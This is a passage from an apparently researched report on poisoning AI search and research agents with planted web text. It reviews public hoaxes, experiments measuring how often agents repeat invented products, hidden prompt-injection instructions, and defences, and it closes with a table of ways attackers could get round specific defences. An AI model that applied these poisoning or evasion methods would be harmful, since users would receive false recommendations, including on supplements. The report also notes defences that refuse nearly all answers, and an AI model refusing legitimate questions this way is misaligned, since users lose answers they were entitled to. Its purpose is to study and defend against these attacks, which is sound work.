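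The right way to test whether the technique still works is to plant a new claim on a new subject. Aritang reports that the day after the CCTV broadcast, a video creator on the Chinese platform Bilibili planted a different fake product and the models recommended it too, though a personal blog is a weak source. Germain's Hula-Hooping page comes close to such a test for Google. It still worked after the first hoax was public, which is evidence that Google had not stopped the technique by then. Neither result measures the effect of what Google has done since, including its change of policy in May.

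The BBC returned to the subject in May 2026 and reported that people were still using the same techniques. That is evidence against a fix in the broadest sense, in which manipulation becomes rarer or more expensive. The evidence is indirect, because people may keep paying for a method that no longer works, particularly if the sellers don't tell them. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026), published in August, five months after the broadcast, likewise describes the risk from GEO abuse in China as growing sharply.

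### What a single case can show

The demonstrations prove that source poisoning is possible and can be very cheap. One success would be enough to prove this, but several people with different aims have succeeded, on different products and in two countries' AI markets. The demonstrations also show that it doesn't require special skill, since Germain wrote an ordinary blog post.

They say almost nothing about how often it works.

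| Case | Cost and time | What the author published | Products that repeated it | Products that did not | Times asked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog ranking | 20 minutes, existing website | One article | Gemini, AI Overviews, ChatGPT | Claude | No count given | Gone by Gizmodo's check |
| Hula-Hooping police | Existing website | One article | AI Overviews | None named | One independent search | Still there after the BBC report |
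| 6 Nimmt! title | About $12 and 20 minutes | Press release, Wikipedia edit | Several, not named in the text | None named | No count given | Edit stood for over a year |
| Bixonimania | No figure given | Two blog posts, two preprints | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT | None named | No count given | First answers by April 2024, end unclear |
| Apollo-9 | One afternoon, purchased software | More than a dozen articles | Two unnamed chatbots, later others | Doubao, according to ByteDance | No count given | Some answers a day after the broadcast |

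The number of attempts is missing, so no success rate can be calculated. The number of people who tried is also missing, and failures rarely become news. If a method works for one person in twenty and twenty people try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and that person is the one who writes the article. In a forum discussion of Germain's piece, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took twenty minutes*, one commenter described having tried the same thing earlier without success. Notopoulos's failure became known mainly because she was responding to a famous success.

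News coverage makes the evidence look broader than it is. Many articles, including Frank Landymore's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* in Futurism, retold Germain's story without independently confirming his test. Gizmodo and Pierre-Louis added evidence by questioning the products directly.

The choice of question also limits what these results show. Stoner picked his game because he would be "filling a vacuum" and contradicting nothing already known. Germain's contests had no rival accounts either, and nobody had written about bixonimania before its inventor did. One reader in SEJeff's thread said he would be more impressed if someone got a model to answer that the United States had won the 2023 World Cup. None of these demonstrations tested whether a blog post can overturn a well-documented fact, so they give no reason to think it can. Only the Apollo-9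 test involved a subject that already had plenty of coverage, but the testers added a new product and didn't have to contradict anything written about the existing ones.

Finally, each result applies only to the version of the product that was tested. The assistants that described bixonimania in April 2024 ran on models that their providers have since replaced. A manipulation that worked in 2024 may fail on today's product, and a later Claude may not repeat the good result from February 2026.

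### Would a person searching the web have done better?

Several readers of Stoner's post objected that he had shown nothing specific to AI. One wrote that if she had been asked who the 6 Nimmt! champion was, she would have searched Google, probably found the same result and had no reason to doubt it. Another accused Stoner of vandalising Wikipedia and bringing in language models to get attention.

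This objection is strong against Stoner's demonstration. Most careful people would accept a footnoted Wikipedia paragraph as the answer to a question about a card game, and the false one remained in view of human readers for more than a year. Bixonimania also fooled people, including researchers who cited a paper openly labeled in its own text as invented.

Other readers replied that an AI answer hides clues about its source. Stoner's website, for example, had only one post, which one of them found suspicious in itself. This argument is stronger for Germain's page than for Stoner's, because the hot-dog ranking was published on the winner's own website. Search experts told Germain that tricks this basic no longer fooled ordinary search engines, but he did not test this.

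The reply depends on how much people trust AI answers. One reader said he distrusts them more than search results, while another described a well-educated relative who accepted ChatGPT's word about its own training data. The loss of visible sources does real harm if most users behave like the relative, but may do little if they behave like the sceptic. The demonstrations recorded what the products wrote and did not measure what readers believed. To find out, researchers would have to ask two groups the same question about a planted claim, give one group a page of links and the other an AI answer, and count how many people in each believed the claim.

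## Experiments on how little planted text it takes

Controlled experiments can provide the success rates that these demonstrations lack. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech ran research agents on the same questions with and without planted text. They used a simulation, so no false claim went onto the live web.

Zhang and colleagues began with 199 topics where people often rely on forum advice and someone could profit by distorting it. They generated 4,334 questions and tested 176 of them in 11 topic groups, such as brunch in Detroit, cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service and dating apps for divorced men over 50. This selection favours the attacker, and they note that it does not represent web searches in general.

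The three agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, are openly available. All three received real Google results through a commercial service and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers put a program between each agent and the search service. When the results included a page the researchers had targeted, the program added a short promotion of an invented company or product to that page's text. Otherwise it changed nothing, so an agent saw the promotion only if its own searches returned the page.

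### Why one page can reach many questions

Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two different questions in the same topic group. OmniThink retrieved 40 recurring pages of user-generated content, Co-STORM 54 and STORM 163. Each agent retrieved one or more such pages in at least 10 of the 11 groups.

This is probably because people phrase a request in many ways but want the same information. Someone who asks how to get out of an Xfinity contract and someone who asks for the quickest way to cancel Comcast both need to know how cancelling works. The agent turns both questions into similar searches, and the search engine returns the same popular thread. Recurrence was highest for cancelling services and for dating apps, where forum discussions can answer many versions of the question. For weight-loss supplements, Co-STORM and OmniThink retrieved no recurring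 page and STORM retrieved only one, perhaps because health authorities dominate those results.

One edit to a recurring page can also reach users of more than one agent. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of the 181 recurring pages that at least one of them retrieved.

### Thirteen words on one page

In the main test, the researchers picked the editable page each agent had retrieved most often in each topic group and added about 13 words to its search snippet. A typical snippet had about 24 words before the addition.

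| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Mention rate over runs with exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Mention rate over all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents retrieved the planted content in 57–76% of runs and cited it in 38–51% of reports. The first range is the exposure rate. The second is the mention rate among runs with exposure, not the citation rate. The agents cited the altered page in 34–61% of all reports.

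Between about 22% and 37% of all reports named the invented company or product, which is a lot for 13 words. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives the lower figure (0.57 × 0.38 ≈ 22%). The upper figure uses STORM's own rates (0.762 × 0.486 ≈ 37%), because the high ends of the ranges come from different systems, 76% from STORM and 51% from Co-STORM.

A strong recommendation and a passing reference each count as one mention. In one report, Co-STORM presented the invented dating app SilverPath as the top choice. In another, OmniThink wrote only that some customers might turn to services such as CancelEase, an invented company that helps people cancel Xfinity.

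Even shorter text had some effect. On the Xfinity questions, when agents were exposed to the planted text, they mentioned the company in 15–43% of runs with about 8 words and 50–72% with about 13 words, depending on the agent. At about 21 words, Co-STORM named the company every time, while OmniThink stayed at 50% even with 131 words. OmniThink passes on only the passages most similar to what it is writing about, so a longer text does not help if OmniThink filters it out. These percentages come from a single topic group, so small differences between them mean little.

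The results also depended on the subject of the planted text. STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in every run that exposed it to the text, but never named an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

### Several pages, and text at the end of a thread

With three target pages per topic instead of one, the mention rate over all runs rose to between 33% and 46%. When the researchers simulated an attacker who posts across a whole subreddit, a Reddit forum devoted to one subject, STORM's mention rate rose to 51%. OmniThink's exposure rose to 86%, but its mention rate fell to 20%, slightly lower than with a single page, so reaching the model more often did not always lead to more mentions.

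These tests make an assumption that helps the attacker. Whenever the target page appeared in the results, the program put the planted words into that page's snippet. On the live web, the search engine selects the snippet and may quote someone else's comment instead.

A further test removed this assumption. The researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and put about 130 planted words at the end, the worst position for an attacker because some agents cut long pages short. With three target pages per topic, the planted text made up only 0.5–3.9% of what the agents retrieved, yet they named the invented product in 30–53% of runs with exposure and 18–31% of all runs. The rates with exposure were 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in the three-page snippet test, although the planted text was ten times as long as in that test.

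The abstract describes the 30–53% range as citation rates from poisoning an entire subreddit, but the results tables show that the figures come from this three-page test and are again mention rates over runs with exposure.

### Why the rate fell to 10% for supplements

Zhang and colleagues then tried 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take substances with little reliable evidence behind them. The planted text promoted a compound that does not exist. It reached Co-STORM in 99 runs, and the report named the compound in 46 runs, or 10% of the total.

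When exposed, Co-STORM named the compound almost as often as before, in 46 of 99 runs (46%) compared with 51% in the main test. The overall rate fell mainly because exposure dropped from 61% to 21.5%, as the supplement questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the same pages. The higher rates in the main test therefore depend heavily on groups of closely related questions. Still, one report in ten named the compound, which is a serious failure for a substance that someone may swallow.

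### Steering the choice between products

Earlier work had shown that a web page's text could change what a live product recommended. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) built 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets. When they asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between the invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon, it recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time. After they added hidden text to that camera's page, the figure rose to 59.4%, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras.

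Most of that hidden text consisted of instructions, so the experiment is mainly evidence about prompt injection, but one finding also applies to planted claims. When the text echoed the user's request, the attacker's camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0–9% for other wordings. Triedman gave a similar explanation of the Cornell results in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, saying that a short snippet can be particularly convincing to a model if it closely resembles the query.

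An attacker who can test and revise the text does better still. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave four models lists of ten products from Amazon's search results and tried to promote the last product on each list. Without added text, that product never reached the top five. In the main versions of their method, a language model wrote an argument or an imitation customer review, checked how the target model ranked the product, and revised the text. With the best version, the product came first in 80.3% of trials and reached the top five in 91.4%.

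These rates are far higher than those in the Cornell study, but the tasks differ. Jin and colleagues put the product on the list themselves, so the model always saw it, and the model had to rank the items it received. A seller on a real shopping site might not be able to test a review repeatedly against the exact list of competitors a customer will see.

### One false page among many true ones

Recommendations rarely have a single right answer. Two experiments from 2026 found that even when a question did have one, true pages often did not outweigh a false page.

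In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated small imitation internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, all about invented people and events so that models could not answer from memory. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could search without limit and the true articles were still there. It made about 6.5 searches and page reads per question with or without the false article, so the contradiction did not prompt it to look further.

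Shah and Ozgur also gave people the same questions and search tool as the AI. The participants answered 98% of the questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small, and the participants knew the world was artificial, which may have made them more careful than ordinary web users.

*DRNOISE* (2026) is a set of 100 research tasks in which the right answer follows from several records but no document states it. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent has to work this out from directories and delivery logs. The researchers then added one document that named the wrong supplier, such as a trade magazine's review. Across the tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 88.7% to 1.0%.

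GPT-5.4 retrieved the false document and at least one true record in every run, but it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly despite the false document. This suggests that its main weakness was how it searched, though in some runs it repeated the false answer even after finding records that refuted it.

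These tasks resemble a data void in that the facts exist but nobody has written them up. When the researchers added a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12% to 63%. That supports Golebiewski and boyd's argument that someone has to write a good page to fill the gap, though the model still got more than a third of the tasks wrong.

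GPT-5.4 was less likely to adopt a false answer from a forum post than from a more formal document, but the difference offers only weak protection. On tasks it had solved before, it adopted the false answer 84% of the time from a trade review, 83% from an apparent audit report and 54% from a hedged, anonymous forum post. For GPT-5.4, at least, Tingwei Zhang of the Cornell team overstated the problem in telling 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment almost the same as a government website.

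### Do stronger models resist better?

The best evidence comes from *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 models the same planted pages. It tried six forms of manipulation on each of 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, for a total of 264 attacks per model. It counted an attack as successful if the answer recommended the attacker's product. The success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

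| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4.6: 0.0% | Haiku 4.5: 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | mini: 0.8% | nano: 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Pro: 9.1% | Flash: 20.1% |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro: 21.2% | 3 Flash: 31.4% |

The larger model in each family resisted attacks better, but size was a poor predictor across families, since GPT-5.4-nano did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evidence that newer models resist better is weak. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 31.4% against the older Gemini 3 Flash. The difference, about 15 attacks out of 264, could be chance.

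Models seem to have improved against hidden instructions, which succeeded in only 0.3% of attacks on average, whereas Nestaas and colleagues had used them effectively on Bing in 2024. The two experiments are too different to show how much models have improved, and the improvement has not extended to planted claims. Three planted pages that appeared to agree independently succeeded in 24.8% of attacks, and three that also cited one another and an invented authority succeeded in 37.2%.

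Agreement between sources mattered more than repetition. The attack succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two that appeared independent, and 77% with three, while extra copies of a single source made little difference. Moving the planted pages up or down the results had no significant effect either, and *SafeSearch* (2025) found that an unreliable website could mislead agents whichever round of searching it appeared in. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust the top result too much, but they tested only that position, so they cannot tell whether the rank or the false article itself caused the collapse.

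A model that resists planted claims on one subject may accept them on another. Chen and colleagues also asked about "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, and planted pages recommending skills that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted nearly every other attack, recommended the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely on what they learned in training and search very little. If so, they would do well on questions about established banks or medicines but have little information about a new product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the invented skills, but it also failed to give a useful answer to any of ten similar questions when no pages had been planted.

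The other experiments don't produce a consistent ranking of models. Chen and colleagues found DeepSeek V4 Flash slightly more resistant than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but in *DRNOISE*, DeepSeek adopted the false answer in 98% of the tasks it had previously solved, compared with 73% for Gemini. Jin and colleagues' attacks succeeded most often against Claude 4, an earlier member of the model family that did best in Chen's test.

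The choice of measure can also change the ranking. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, GPT-5 looks more fragile than the older GPT-4o when measured by percentage points of accuracy lost (47 versus 23), but less fragile when measured by the share of original accuracy kept (28% versus 14%).

### From the laboratory to the product

Most of these experiments assumed that the planted text would reach the model, so they measured only the second factor in the formula. Their results should be compared with the Cornell mention rates given exposure, not with the rates over all runs.

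| Study | Models or products | How the planted text reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini in three open agents | Only if the agent's search returned the target page |
| Nestaas and colleagues | Bing Copilot, Perplexity | In most tests, the question named the researchers' website |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4, Grok-3 | The researchers put it in the list of products |
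| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5, o3, o1, GPT-4o and two smaller models | The researchers placed it first in the results |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three others | The agent searched a closed collection that contained it |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 models | It replaced one to three of the search results |

The Cornell experiments have the most realistic retrieval but use the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, which was more than two years old by late 2026. A current model in the same agents might name the invented product less often. How much less is unclear from these studies, since Chen's results for current models range from 0% to 31%.

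Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on OpenAI's and Google's research agents, which search from the companies' own servers, where outsiders cannot alter the results. The only other way to test them was to post the planted text on live sites such as Reddit, where real people would have read it and other AI systems could have repeated it. The researchers considered this unethical, so they recorded only which pages the commercial agents cited.

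Nestaas and colleagues partly avoided this problem. They put their invented products on their own website, which ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, and told Bing and Perplexity to look there. This protected other users, but it also guaranteed that Bing and Perplexity would see the pages. In another test, they put a hidden instruction on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly in searches about the laboratory. Both products followed the instruction when asked an ordinary question. In that test the products found the page themselves, but it contained an instruction on a page the researchers already owned, not a false claim on someone else's.

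The Cornell simulation also had no moderators, so every planted comment stayed up. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years. If moderators removed half of the planted comments before a search engine recorded them, Co-STORM's exposure rate in the main test would fall from 61% to about 30%, and its mention rate over all runs from 31% to about 15%. Zhang doubts that moderators could remove that many, because a planted restaurant recommendation looks just like a real customer's, and a food forum can't reasonably ban people from naming restaurants they like.

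## Experiments on defences

Moderators can only police their own sites, but a provider can intervene after its search has returned a planted page. Researchers have tested defences that exclude certain kinds of site, filter the retrieved text, check the finished answer, look for corroboration or decline to answer. All of these can discard honest material along with the planted text, so a useful test measures that loss as well as the fall in successful attacks. It also matters whether the test included an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and changes method to get past it.

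### Dropping user-generated content

The bluntest defence is to ignore sites that outsiders can edit. Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on their 176 questions with and without results from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Blocking these platforms stops the researchers' attack, because all its target pages were on them. It doesn't block pages that people publish on their own sites, such as Finch's ranking or Germain's hot-dog article, and an attacker who learned of the block could switch to a forum that isn't blocked.

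Co-STORM did not search further to replace the missing pages. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9 and were about 6% shorter.

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but the loss they measured was small. When a language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. They warn that neither measure is very sensitive to the kind of source a report uses, and that the grades mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes. A report on cancelling Xfinity could lose every account from people who had cancelled and still get the same grade. To find out how much blocking reduces the reports' usefulness, researchers would have to ask people trying to cancel which report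 helped them more.

### Screening text by how it reads

A provider that wants to keep using forums as sources can screen each text before the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls this would take if a language model did the screening. Checking only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. They did not report how many planted texts such a check would catch.

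The Cornell researchers did test a cheaper filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Some earlier attacks used computer-optimised strings of words that read like gibberish and so had high perplexity, but the Cornell attack used ordinary sentences. The researchers compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 honest snippets of similar length, and the planted ones were more fluent as a group on all three measures. A filter that removed the most surprising text would therefore have removed honest forum posts first. Removing the most fluent text instead would help only a little. Given one planted and one honest snippet, picking the more fluent one would find the planted text 62–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

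### Matched honest and dishonest pages

In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) paired each dishonest page with an honest one, so that a filter could not score well just by blocking every optimised page. They started with 1,000 questions and five pages from Google's top results for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote one of the five pages in two ways. The honest rewrite used GEO techniques, such as clearer structure and more authoritative phrasing, without changing any facts. The distorting rewrite used the same techniques but added a false claim in at least three places, with support such as invented experts and studies.

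The researchers kept a question only if both rewrites passed automatic quality checks, which left 250 questions. They removed three more after checking the material by hand. If the original page was on Wikipedia or a government or university site, they gave the distorted version an address that looked like a blog's or review site's, since an attacker could not easily publish on the original site.

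Three open-weight models (Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.5-35B and Llama-4-Scout), whose parameters anyone can download, answered the remaining 247 questions. Another model scored each answer 1 if it asserted the false claim without hedging, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. Without a defence, the average attack success rate, counting these half marks, was 55.7%. About 32% of answers asserted the false claim without hedging, and another 47% scored 0.5.

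| Defence | Attack success rate | Change in points | Passages blocked when all pages were unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | – | – |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0% | −1.7, not significant | 0.43% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% | −3.2 | 0.65% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | −26.5 | 2.30% |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 are general safety filters that screen for harmful content, such as abuse or dangerous instructions. A calm paragraph that cites an invented study contains no such content. Both filters flagged under 1% of passages, even when one of the five pages was distorted.

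Zheng and colleagues also report that Granite Guardian made 74 of Llama-4's answers worse and only 57 better. They suggest the filter removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim. This explanation is doubtful, because Granite flagged only about 17 of roughly 2,780 passages in that condition, far too few to change 131 answers. Most of the changes probably had another cause, such as variation between runs. Differences of two or three points between filters are therefore weak evidence that one is better, but C-GEO Guard's effect was much larger and similar for all three models.

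### How the purpose-built detector works

C-GEO Guard is a small model that Zheng and colleagues built for this threat. It converts each passage into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, so that passages written in a similar way get similar vectors. In training, the researchers moved the vectors of distorted passages closer together and away from those of honest ones, including honest rewrites of the same pages. They sorted the distorted examples into eight overlapping classes, such as fake authority and fake citation, and calculated an average vector for each class. The score of a new passage is its highest similarity to any of the eight averages:

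score(e) = max (e · c₁, e · c₂, …, e · c₈)

Here e is the passage's vector and c₁ to c₈ are the class averages. The detector blocks the passage if its score is at least 0.90.

The detector recognises a way of writing and never checks whether a claim is true. This makes it useful in a data void, since it needs no knowledge of the subject, but weak against plain lies. If Finch's simply wrote "we won the regional craft prize in 2024", the sentence might resemble none of the eight classes. Zheng and colleagues found some sign of this weakness in the attacks that still succeeded, which seemed to replace facts directly rather than use the patterns the detector had learned.

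On questions without a distorted page, accuracy was an average of 0.2 points higher with the detector. This is a good result, though an attack success rate of about 29% is still high.

Two further tests of the detector, both with Qwen, were run on text that Claude had not written. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the pages under the same instructions, the detector cut the attack success rate from 55.7% to 22.1%, but accuracy with the honest rewrites also fell, from 86.8% to 82.6%. When GPT-5.5 worked from new instructions that didn't mention the eight classes or require the claim to appear three times, the attack success rate fell from 50.6% to 34.4%. These results show that the detector didn't rely only on Claude's phrasing, but its effect shrank from 26.5 points to 16.2 when the instructions changed, even though nobody was trying to evade it.

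### What a low false positive rate costs

Every fifth page in that experiment was an optimised rewrite. If planted text is much rarer on the live web, even an accurate filter will remove mostly honest text. Suppose that a search system retrieves 10,000 passages and 1% of them are planted. A filter catches half of the planted passages and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones:

Planted passages removed: 100 × 0.50 = 50

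Honest passages removed: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

Four out of five passages this filter removes are not planted. Planted text would have to make up nearly 4% of all passages before it accounted for half of those removed.

A stricter setting makes the imbalance worse. On a separate set of passages, Zheng and colleagues found that C-GEO Guard caught 64.6% of distorted passages and flagged 2.6% of clean ones at its usual threshold of 0.90. At the stricter threshold of 0.84, it caught 89.5% but flagged 10.7% of clean ones. If 1% of 10,000 passages were planted, the stricter setting would catch about 25 more of them and remove about 800 more clean ones.

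Losing some honest pages to the filter may be acceptable on a popular subject, where other honest pages contain the same information. In a data void, the filter may remove the only honest page and leave the planted one.

### Demoting optimised pages

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reduction. Its defence cut the average attack success rate from 50.32% to 6.20% across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But these attacks contained no planted claims. Each attack rewrote a page to make it more attractive to an AI system while keeping the facts, and succeeded if the answer cited the page.

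The defence, GEO Defender, works in two stages. First, a small ranking model orders ten candidate pages and passes the top five to the model that writes the answer. Li and colleagues trained the ranking model on 36 examples to place an original page, and another relevant page, above the rewritten version. The answering model then receives guidelines on which sources to trust. Another language model compiled these guidelines by comparing cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed. On GPT-5.5, the ranking model alone reduced attack success from 45.45% to 10.06%, the guidelines alone to 10.39%, and the two together to 5.03%.

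Simpler measures did far less. A perplexity filter left the average at 50.03%. It flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages and 252 of the 5,544 honest ones, which fits the Cornell result. A short instruction to be wary of manipulated sources reduced the average to 46.98%. The instruction worked best on GPT-5.5, but it also made that model use honest sources less. Their use fell from about 90% to 72% of the level in answers with no rewritten page.

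By the study's own measures, GEO Defender did very little harm to honest pages or answer quality. Answers cited about 94% as many honest pages as they did when no page had been rewritten. On a scale from −2 to 2, answer quality changed by an average of −0.01, although GPT-5.5's answers got slightly worse (−0.12).

These measures don't account for owners who optimise honest pages. *Counter-GEO-Bench* classes a rewrite that keeps the facts as legitimate, so a good defence lets it through, whereas Li and colleagues treat it as the attack. A barometer repairer in Port Allard who tidied up a truthful page could lose his place in the answer. Some of the pages would also have been cited without any rewriting. A page picked at random from ten has an even chance of being among the five that reach the model. A defence that reduces citations to 6% is probably also hiding pages that deserved to be cited.

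### Checking the finished answer

A provider can also inspect the answer before the user sees it. To test whether manipulated reports look unusual, Zhang and colleagues compared each one with the report the same agent had written on the same question without planted text. On a scale where 1 means nearly identical in meaning, the average similarity was 0.86–0.89, depending on the agent. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored 0.72–0.80, so the manipulated reports did not look unusual.

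This comparison may make manipulation look harder to detect than it is, because two reports on the same question resemble each other more than reports on different questions do. The similarity between two clean reports on the same question would be a fairer standard. The conclusion is still plausible, because adding an invented restaurant to a list of real ones changes little of the text, and a provider has no clean version of the report to compare with the manipulated one.

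Zheng and colleagues tested a different kind of check, from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. It prompts the answering model to judge whether its draft follows from the retrieved passages, and replaces the draft with a refusal if it does not. With Gemma, the check replaced 6.8% of answers when a page was distorted and 6.4% when all pages were clean. With Qwen, it replaced 3.2% when a page was distorted and 4.9% when all pages were clean. This kind of check can't be expected to catch planted claims, because the false answer follows from the planted page.

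With Llama-4, the same check reduced attack success to 0.4%, the lowest rate in the study, by refusing over 98% of all answers. Accuracy on clean pages fell from 82.4% to 1.8%, so attack success alone would make the check look more useful than it was.

### Looking for agreement among pages

Checking whether a planted page is true requires evidence from outside that page, and the other search results are the most obvious source. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the question separately from each page. A second model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and writes the final answer from that group. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.

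If seven out of ten pages give one answer and three planted pages give another, the system keeps the seven. If the contradiction test made no mistakes and fewer than half the pages were planted, the system would keep every honest page and no planted ones. For an imperfect test, Shen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which requires that at most a fifth of the pages are planted, the test's errors are rare enough and there are many pages.

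On one set of questions, prompt injection through the top-ranked page reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 77% to 49%. With the defence, the attack reduced accuracy from 76% to 70%. On another set, the attack reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2% without the defence and from 66.0% to 59.6% with it. When there was no attack, the defence therefore lowered accuracy by at most one point, though it needs an extra model call for every page. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for attacks with false statements.

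The approach has an advantage over detectors that judge style, because an attacker gains little by polishing the text. But agreement is useful only where honest pages exist. In the experiments, the system first dropped any page that did not answer the question. In Port Allard, this would remove the weather pages and leave the page from Finch's, with no other page to contradict it. The method would also favour three planted pages over two honest ones. It doesn't check whether pages that agree are independent, so ten sites that republish one press release count as ten pages in agreement.

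Recommendations are another difficulty. Shen and colleagues assume that a planted page promoting a product will lead to an answer that contradicts the others, which is reasonable for a question with one right answer, such as which car sells best. But pages recommending different Mexican restaurants don't contradict each other, and in the Cornell experiments the invented restaurant appeared alongside real ones.

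### Declining to answer

When nothing corroborates a claim, the model can decline to answer. Models already do this well when the search finds nothing useful. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested whether they also decline when the search finds something false. Setiawan gave three small models the same questions with different sets of passages. The misleading set had one passage with the answer changed, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer, and four passages that did not contain the answer. This resembles a data void, since the only passage that answers the question is false.

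| Method | Questions answered from misleading passages | Questions answered from good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to decline | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to decline if evidence is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with the model's own knowledge | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Comparison of each passage with that knowledge | 14.0% | 54.7% |

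With the instruction to decline, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the passages contained no answer, but 41.6% when one passage contained a false answer. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the false name. Setiawan explains that the instruction makes a model check whether it has enough information, and a planted passage supplies enough. The instruction also led the models to withhold answers when the passages were good, and nearly half of those answers had been correct.

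In the comparison with the model's own knowledge, the model also answers from memory, and the system declines to answer if the two answers conflict. This stopped most false answers, but it made the models decline half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from good passages. Checking each passage against the remembered answer reduced that share to 31%. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools rather than defences ready for use.

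Both checks depend on the model knowing something about the subject. In one pairing of model and question set, the model had no answer from memory 95% of the time, and the comparison reduced the rate of answers from misleading passages only from 13.6% to 13.0%. A model asked about a craft prize in Port Allard would also have no answer from memory. All three models were small, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Larger ones may do better because they remember more, but no model can remember a product that appeared after its training.

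Training a model to decline has a similar drawback. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models trained to answer only from retrieved documents and decline otherwise. Their accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% and from 57.9% to 24.5%, largely because they declined questions that other models answered correctly. Part of the drop occurred because the benchmark also accepts answers from memory, which these models had learned not to give.

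An increase in refusals does not show that a system has noticed an attack either. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) withdrew an earlier suggestion that providers could use refusals as a simple warning signal. Irrelevant passages alone made the model decline every time, and 57.6% of the answers that adopted the corrupted claim also counted as refusals, since an answer can express doubt and still pass on the false claim.

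### Attackers who know the defence

Several of these experiments varied the attack, but none of the results above comes from an attacker who studied the defence and redesigned the planted text to defeat it.

| Defence | How the researchers varied the attack | A response they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking user-generated sites | No variation | Publishing on a site outside the list |
| C-GEO Guard | A different rewriting model and different instructions | Revising the text until its score falls below the threshold |
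| GEO Defender | Four rewriting methods absent from its training | Choosing rewrites that the ranking model does not demote |
| *ReliabilityRAG* | Different positions and numbers of attacked pages | Writing text that the contradiction test misreads |
| Comparison with the model's knowledge | Different kinds of false name, date and number | Choosing subjects the model knows nothing about |

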